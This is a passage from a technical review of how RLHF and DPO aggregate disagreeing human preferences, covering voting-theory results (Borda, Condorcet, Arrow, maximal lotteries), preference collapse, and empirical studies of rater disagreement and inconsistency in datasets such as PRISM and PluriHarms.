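The right-hand side adds up the wins raters gave to answer a, and the left-hand side adds up the wins the fitted model predicts for it. A reward model gives each answer only one score, so when raters disagree it often cannot match the results of every contest, but it must still match each answer's total wins. The left-hand side rises as r(a) rises, so an answer with more total wins must get a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published the same identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry published their model.

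The result also applies to DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the factor by which DPO raises or lowers an answer's probability follows the same Borda order.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this differs from majority rule. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

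| Contest | Result | Wins added |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5–0 | Red 5, green 0 |
| Red against blue | 2–3 | Red 2, blue 3 |
| Blue against green | 3–2 | Blue 3, green 2 |
| Total | | Red 7, blue 6, green 2 |

Red has the most wins, so a reward model fitted to these judgements gives it the highest score. Strong enough training would then make a model answer "red" nearly every time. But three of the five people put blue first. Blue also beats both other options head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory.

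Without green, blue would beat red three to two. Adding green reverses the result, although nobody likes green best and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

For a language model, the list of options is the set of answers the developer sampled. In the colour example, red wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and blue wins if green makes up less. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two types of people and three answers in which raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. This effect persists even with unlimited comparison data.

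This matters in practice because a language model may write the same answer in a dozen slightly different ways, and each version counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that twelve paraphrases count for about as much as one answer. The developer then has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as the same.

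The way developers prepare the data can also change the voting rule. Some collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Blue would win under this rule, with two contests to red's one. To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each. This ruled out a majority vote on those pairs, and so affected how the raters' disagreements were likely to be settled.

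Real reward models break the condition that scores are independent, because they use one set of parameters to score every answer to every prompt. The result can be worse than any standard voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof for reward models that add up fixed features of an answer. It shows that the fitted model can score B higher than A even when every rater prefers A. This happens when other comparisons dominate the fit and pull the shared parameters the wrong way. Later work extended the proof to more flexible models. The proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are.

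### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers slightly prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. For the poorer minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Including it does more good on average, but the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

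More comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose everyone values answer A at zero. In one population, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. If people always choose the answer they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B. The two datasets are identical, so no analysis of them could show which answer is better on average.

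Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model does rank answers by their average value when hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every answer. A rater's passing lapse of attention might fit that description, but family income does not, because it changes how much people value some answers but not others.

People may also reveal the strength of their preferences by how consistently they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who barely prefers one answer will often pick the other. Suppose 80% of the customers mildly prefer other content and pick it 56% of the time, while the remaining 20% strongly prefer the grant information and pick it 98% of the time. The grant information then wins about 55% of all comparisons. If the first group always picked the other content, the grant information would win only about 20%. Much of the theory that follows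 depends on people wavering in this way, a psychological assumption that can't be tested by mathematics alone.

### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread indicates that an answer's score depends on who judges it or which instructions they follow. The spread would remain even with unlimited data, because it measures disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

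The team tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison, without labels to distinguish them, has to combine two criteria in one score. The team took 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

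| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, cautious use | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautious use" means judging an answer by the score it would exceed 99% of the time, near the bottom of its range. A harmful answer that some raters would find very helpful has a high average score but a very low bottom score, so the safe answer scores higher. The improvement came from this caution, because when the team used the average of the range instead, the distributional models favoured the harmful answer slightly more often than the ordinary model did, in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases.

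The models' scores also showed that the data were mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. For the version with an average and a spread, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the two combined.

The test hid the instruction better than Anthropic's original data did. In that data, the two groups of raters had mostly seen different kinds of prompts, so a reward model could guess from the prompt which instruction applied. The team therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is a choice about whose view counts, because it nearly gives a veto to whichever group likes an answer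 least. That seems reasonable for instructions on sabotage, but on a political question it could rule out every answer except a refusal.

### How training magnifies a majority

The reward model only supplies scores, and the next stage of training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. For raters who split 70–30 between A and B, the exact solution to the training objective gives these odds of A against B:

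final odds = starting odds × (7/3)^(1/β)

With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the odds are 7/3 to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. The odds also depend on the starting model, as the table shows.

| Starting probability of A | Final probability, β = 1 | Final probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | More than 99.99% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so the model in the first row gives the majority's answer only about a fifth of the time. If the penalty is weak, the model stops giving the minority's answer. Neither setting reproduces the raters' split unless the starting model happens to be balanced.

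*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which people are divided but the model always gives the same answer. The paper traces the problem to the KL penalty, which ties the result to a starting model that nobody has aligned with human preferences. A perfect reward model would not remove the bias, and neither would replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family. The paper proposes a different penalty, called preference matching, which aims to make the model give each answer in proportion to people's preference for it. In the two-answer case, the penalty would do this if it measured movement from an even split instead of from the starting model. With β at 1, the result would be 70–30 wherever training began.

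Matching the split among raters is not always a good aim. If 70 raters pick the correct dose of a medicine and 30 pick a wrong one, a chatbot should not give the wrong dose 30% of the time. Even on matters of taste, matching may please fewer people. If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always answers A gives a random user their preferred answer 70% of the time. A model that matches the split does so only 58% of the time, because its answers vary independently of who is asking. The case for matching is stronger when variety is valuable in itself, as in creative writing, or when repeating a single answer to millions of people would make a minority view disappear.

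### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some researchers avoid giving each answer a single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Remi Munos and others introduced in 2023, the developer trains a model that takes two answers and predicts how many people would choose the first. Training then becomes a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the share of people who would prefer its answer. The developer looks for the model that does best against its toughest opponent:

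maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own answers. Developers approximate it by having a model compete against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty for both players.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that, without the penalty, this procedure reproduces a 1965 voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. It is maximal if no other lottery would beat it on average, when each contest between two answers is weighted by the size of the majority. When one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the colour example it always picks blue, whether or not green is on the list.

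Sometimes no such winner exists. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery picks each colour a third of the time. A reward model would have to score all three equally, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably leave one slightly ahead. Strong optimisation would then make that colour the language model's regular answer.

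Maximal lotteries protect minorities less than their name may suggest. They spread probability across answers only when majorities form a cycle or tie. If a question has two possible answers and 51% of people prefer one, that answer gets all the probability. Nash learning without a penalty therefore collapses onto the majority's answer in this case, as RLHF does with a very weak penalty. The advantage of Nash learning is that the winner doesn't depend on which other answers the developer sampled. This protection is incomplete, since Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can.

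### How much a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a trained model can fall short of giving people what they value. They assume that each person's value for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and measure success by the average across people. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the best achievable average.

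People in this model choose according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that someone picks the answer they value more is σ(η · d), where d is the difference in value and η measures how reliably they choose. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Their main results use the quantity

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

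| Condition | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model may move any distance from its starting point | K | More than K, at most K²; at least about η when η is large |
| Model must stay near its starting point | K | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Developer does not draw the two answers in a pair independently | K | No upper limit |

Gölz and colleagues suppose, for example, that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. Then η is about 4.6 and K is about 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average. RLHF guarantees about 18% if the model may move freely.

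No method can do better than K when each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers. In the proof, a small group values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every comparison between two answers splits evenly. The special answer then has a much higher average value than the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, when each rater supplies several comparisons.

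The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those the model tends to give. In the proof, answer A has some value for almost everyone, while answer B has great value for a tiny minority and none for anyone else. Nearly every comparison includes a popular third answer, C, and raters hardly ever compare A directly with B. Both usually lose to C, but B's few supporters give it slightly more wins than A, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never gives C, the penalty keeps it from learning to do so. That leaves only A and B, and training favors B because of its higher score.

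Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. InstructGPT was closer to this unsolved case, because most of the answers that OpenAI's raters compared came from closely related models. Applying DPO to a public dataset of another model's answers is closer to the bad case. All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they are useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how much value a typical chatbot loses.

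### The average across types of people

Gölz and colleagues take the average as their goal, and Shirali and colleagues argue for it. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own reward for every answer, and ask how to combine these rewards when everyone must share one model. Comparisons determine a type's rewards only up to a constant, because adding the same number to all of them changes none of that type's choices. A sensible way of combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever those constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums have this property. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type does not, because which type is worst off depends on the constants. If every person counts equally, the weighted sum is the average.

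The argument assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, a unit reflects how consistently someone chooses. A decisive person therefore counts as caring more than a hesitant one, and a careful rater as caring more than a tired one, even when the answers matter equally to both.

The average and the Borda count can disagree even in everyday cases. Shirali and colleagues give the example of people who want summaries of different lengths. One third strongly favour long summaries, another third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium. Short and long tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first because it gets about 50.3% of the choices against each of the other two.

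They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans, who were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Replies ranged from A, "very likely", to D, "not at all likely". The team estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. The Borda count ranked C first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward ranked D first. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an opponent changed the Borda winner. The team selected this question as an illustration, and respondents were not judging chatbot answers, but the team reports similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

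A developer cannot learn how answers rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it collects. One proof adds a large group of people who like all answers equally, and scales up everyone else's rewards to compensate. The average stays the same, but the comparisons move closer and closer to an even split. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons known to come from the same rater, even an unnamed one, are enough to estimate how much people differ and to correct DPO approximately. Anthropic's public file of comparisons from 2022 does not show which ones came from the same rater.

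They then consider the best possible data, in which every type of person judges every pair. A training loss that finds the optimal model from such data exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. To see why agreement is informative, suppose one type prefers A to B with odds of 4 to 1 and another prefers B to A with odds of 2 to 1. The odds of both choosing A rather than both choosing B are 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding rewards, so the cases where all types agree can be used to calculate the sum of rewards across types, and therefore the average.

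Throwing away every pair on which types disagree is very wasteful. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, independently of the others, all ten agree on about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues proved that when there are more than three types whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any consistent loss for direct methods such as DPO must ignore all the pairs on which types disagree. A loss is consistent if it leads to the right model given enough data. A developer can avoid this tradeoff between consistency and using all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more training and storage.

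### When compromise is better than majority rule

With only two answers, the Borda count and majority rule always agree. With three or more, they can differ. Red is less obviously the wrong result for the five people than Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of them rank blue last. Red would be a sensible colour for a room the five had to share. A chatbot's default tone is similar, since all users get the same one, and a style that few people dislike may serve them better than one that 60% love and 40% cannot stand. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and the usual complaint is that it rewards blandness.

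The Borda count's compromise makes sense only if the options cover the range of views. The count treats the number of options someone ranks between two answers as a sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other, which is arbitrary when the options are whatever a language model happened to write. Majority rule is therefore safer when the answers are sampled haphazardly or chosen by someone with a stake in the outcome. It also suits a panel of citizens with real authority over a model, because its members could check that most of them preferred the winner, whereas a Borda result may depend on answers they had all rejected. On matters of fact, Condorcet's argument about independent judges also supports majority rule.

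Neither rule handles the Pell Grant well if people choose consistently, because a small group has far more at stake than everyone else. Averaging the strength of people's preferences would help that group, but it could also give great influence to a few people with extreme views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. The average also ignores how benefits are shared. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but many people would think the first answer fairer. For some questions, a developer may protect a minority's interest better with a fixed rule than by relying on a method of counting preferences.

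Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, explains why no voting rule is free of such complaints. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while following unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives and avoiding a dictator. The Borda count does not ignore irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting on each pair does, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

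Arrow's theorem does not show that training a model on many people's preferences is hopeless or that all methods are equally bad. It covers only rules that use rankings alone, not those that also use how strongly people feel. A chatbot also does not need a complete ranking of answers, and it can choose among them at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy the main conditions once they are restated for random choice. This solution suits a question about colours better than one about safety, because each user receives a single answer drawn from the lottery, which may be the dangerous one.

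Shirali and colleagues use a strengthened version of Arrow's theorem in one of their proofs that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average ranking. Anonymous comparisons lack information that better records could supply, but no amount of data would remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions.

The comparison with elections also has limits. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model can produce a vast range of related answers, and that the model changes while developers collect data.

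### Raters who vote strategically

Any method that counts votes gives people a reason to consider how best to cast them. In the colour example, blue would win if two of the three people who like it best falsely reported that they preferred green to red. Red would fall from seven wins to five, green would rise to four, and blue would have six. With only one false report, red and blue would tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss this incentive briefly, citing earlier work on elections, but present no evidence that raters act on it. A typical contractor would find it hard to do so, because they see a small fraction of the comparisons, do not know how others have judged them and may lose the job for disagreeing too often with the researchers' own choices. The danger seems greater where people care about the result and can coordinate, as when an organised group of users rates a chatbot's political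 answers or a public panel has real power over a model.

Switching to another rule would not remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s companion to Arrow's theorem, shows that any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options, each of which could win, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. Methods that weigh strength of feeling also give raters a reason to misreport. If a developer infers strength from consistency, raters can gain influence by never varying their answers, and if it asks them directly how much they care, they can exaggerate. Recording which judgements came from the same person would make some of this manipulation easier to detect, although an honest rater with unusual views could look much like a strategic one.

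## Measurements of preference data: disagreement, inconsistency and limited choices

Theorems about combining preferences assume that each recorded comparison accurately reports what somebody prefers. Checking this assumption requires data that show which judgements came from the same person. Since 2024, several research teams have released datasets that give each rater a code. Researchers have used these datasets to study how much people disagree and how often one person gives conflicting answers. They have also examined whether raters had a real choice.

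### Who disagrees in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for research participants. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. The team then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

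At the start of a conversation, up to four models replied to the participant's message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to keep participants from anchoring on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants had no guidelines on what makes a good reply. A slider can record how much better one reply is than another. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people are less consistent when they use a scale than when they make a simple choice, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

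In the survey, most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should be aligned with their values, with answers spread across the scale and an average of 54.

Background had some influence on what people chose to discuss. The team sorted opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the possible links were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But people of very different backgrounds often asked the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious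 participants, for instance, asked whether God exists. Participants who asked the same question still differed in which replies they liked, so topic choice does not explain all the disagreement.

The ranking of the models also depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, one small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of this movement is probably chance, because samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings. Performance also varied depending on the type of conversation. One model did very well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern.

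For the United States and the United Kingdom, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of at least 300 people, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. They used these samples to simulate a small group picking one model for a whole country. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found each group's favourite model, and checked how well everyone else had scored it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but they chose worse for people who were not white, which the national average alone would not show.

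No model came close to satisfying everybody. The most popular one among Americans was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Picking at random from four replies would give 25%.

The two national samples support only rough conclusions about differences within those countries, because participants were English-speaking online workers and even the matched samples were somewhat skewed relative to recent census data. The rest of the dataset covers many countries with few participants from each, and it leans towards people who are white, Western and educated, so it cannot show what Kenyans or Indonesians in general prefer.

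### One hundred people, the same 150 prompts

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in subject. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 100 people all rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of several thousand prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. The team selected mostly borderline versions, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

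Ratings depended far more on the prompt's content than on the rater. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis also included interactions between traits. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts.

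They conclude that the disagreement is not just noise, because it varies systematically with the rater and the kind of harm. Political affiliation and ethnicity, for example, slightly changed the weight people gave to harm to children. Predictions tailored to each rater were also more accurate than one prediction for everyone, which would be hard to explain if people answered at random. But a rater's demographic profile is a poor substitute for asking them their views. Because each person rated each prompt only once, the data cannot show how much of the unexplained variation reflects lasting personal views and how much would have changed if people had rated the prompts again the next day.

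### When one person gives conflicting answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decision-making. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

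To see whether chatbot raters behave this way, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same reply, from the same model to the same message, more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What the score reflects | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
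| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

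In the most striking case, one participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same friendly offer of help each time, and gave it scores that covered almost the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain this. The reply about West is different because a reader could reasonably find it either balanced or evasive, and the same person might judge it differently on different days.

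Forty-four cases are too few to support the percentages, and because the team chose cases with conflicting scores, the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own view of whether anybody could care about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. Some raters may have had reasons the researchers could not see. For instance, participants scored opening replies side by side, so a plain greeting might have looked worse next to a warmer one.

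### How common the inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the scores each rater gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is normal and not confined to a few careless raters.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. For PRISM, the main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), but an appendix reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same level of similarity. The paper does not explain the difference. The team says it matched pairs by their prompts, and PRISM participants scored several replies to each prompt, so the larger count may include many cases where someone just liked one reply better than another. Even in the smaller count, the two replies were identical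 in only 65 of the 136 pairs.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. The other three pairs are a better test of consistency because the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate the same controls while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, but it is hard to see how the rater's values could explain the gap between those two scores.

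### Removing the inconsistent raters

The most practical result concerns the labels that a developer would use in training. Ghafouri and colleagues took groups of PluriHarms prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within the theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

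A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. People with ratios below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The paper reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

That percentage is hard to match to the published details. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Verdicts changed on 17 of 150 prompts (about 11%) when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The percentage may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or nearly 19%, but it would then combine the results of two different filters.

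The ratio also has a weakness as a measure of whether someone has real views. Li and colleagues designed prompts on the same theme to differ in how dangerous they are. A rater who separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will therefore give more varied ratings than a rater who marks them all as harmful. The first rater looks less consistent and also gives lower ratings on average, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found. If many raters were like this, filtering would remove a more permissive view of harm and leave a stricter one. The developer would then be changing whose values the data represent while believing it had only removed noise.

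### The case for using the ratings anyway

Ghafouri and colleagues answer two objections that many developers would raise: that errors cancel out over enough raters, and that a reward model could learn how reliable each person is. They argue that errors do not cancel out when they lean in one direction, as the harm ratings appear to, and that a single reliability figure would treat a person with no opinion the same as a person whose opinion depends on the wording. The second answer is stronger because the first relies on the ratio. A developer can safely ignore a person with no opinion, but should ask a better question of a person whose opinion depends on the wording.

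A related objection is that wavering can be informative, since under the Bradley–Terry model it indicates a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where people are weighing real considerations, but they object to training on variation that comes from having no view or from surface details such as the order of the answers.

Inattention might also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. This makes it unlikely that a few identifiable bad raters are responsible, but any rater might still have lapses in attention, for example when scoring a greeting for the third time.

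They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. They argue that human ratings remain important even as developers turn to rewards that a program can check, because people's judgements still guide safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use, or whether filtering them out would produce better models.

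### Answers that raters never saw

Even a consistent rater can choose only among the responses shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. Similarly, some people who write to a model about struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, raters' choices will rarely show that anyone wanted the other kind.

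To find out whether this happens, the team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as for travel ideas or help with a wedding toast. For each request, they chose among four replies: the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model and three the researchers had selected to express different values.

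Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in international surveys. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for a balanced reply and 0 for a traditional or survival reply, then averaged each person's scores.

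People varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries differed little from one another. The original surveys found large gaps between countries, but they asked about topics such as God and abortion rather than requests such as writing a wedding toast. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, score the replies on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had scores in the region the models covered.

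The 41% figure depends on excluding every case in which a person chose the default Llama reply. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other three replies, which gave those values two chances to be chosen. That is a fair reason, but the figure therefore describes only choices among the deliberately varied replies and does not show that 59% of people dislike what chatbots normally write. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial minority in each country still leaned towards survival values.

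### Widening the choice

Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. More randomness changes the wording of the answers but not necessarily the values they express. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only 15% of sets of four replies generated this way contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival reply.

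Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. The simplest version is a single instruction to the model, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can make each one different from the others. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction doesn't mention tradition or security. The models could evidently write such replies already, but rarely did so by default.

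The team then tested whether the wider choice changes what a model can learn. They generated candidate answers to PRISM prompts in three ways. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred one of the four values, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. The table covers the smaller Llama model after DPO training. It shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the target value more strongly than the original did. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

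| Target value | One model, sampled repeatedly | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Collecting replies from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied replies. The middle column uses the original replies from PRISM, which drew on many models partly for diversity. A simulated rater with completely fixed traditional values could barely shift a model trained on those replies, because the rater had too little to choose between. Other training methods mostly showed the same pattern, though some gains were small.

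This test used no human preferences. GPT-4o both supplied the choices and judged the results, so a mistaken idea of "traditional" would have counted as success. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because what matters is the comparison between the three sets of candidates, and the same judge handled all three. The test supports their claim about candidates but does not establish that religious users would like the resulting model.

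Asking for variety also gives the model that writes the answers a new kind of influence. It selects which values to represent and predicts what a traditional person would want to hear, and it may get this wrong. The mix of candidates can also change which answer wins overall, as adding green did in the example with five people and three colours. No set of candidates is neutral, but a developer who checks which values the candidates represent can at least notice when one is missing.

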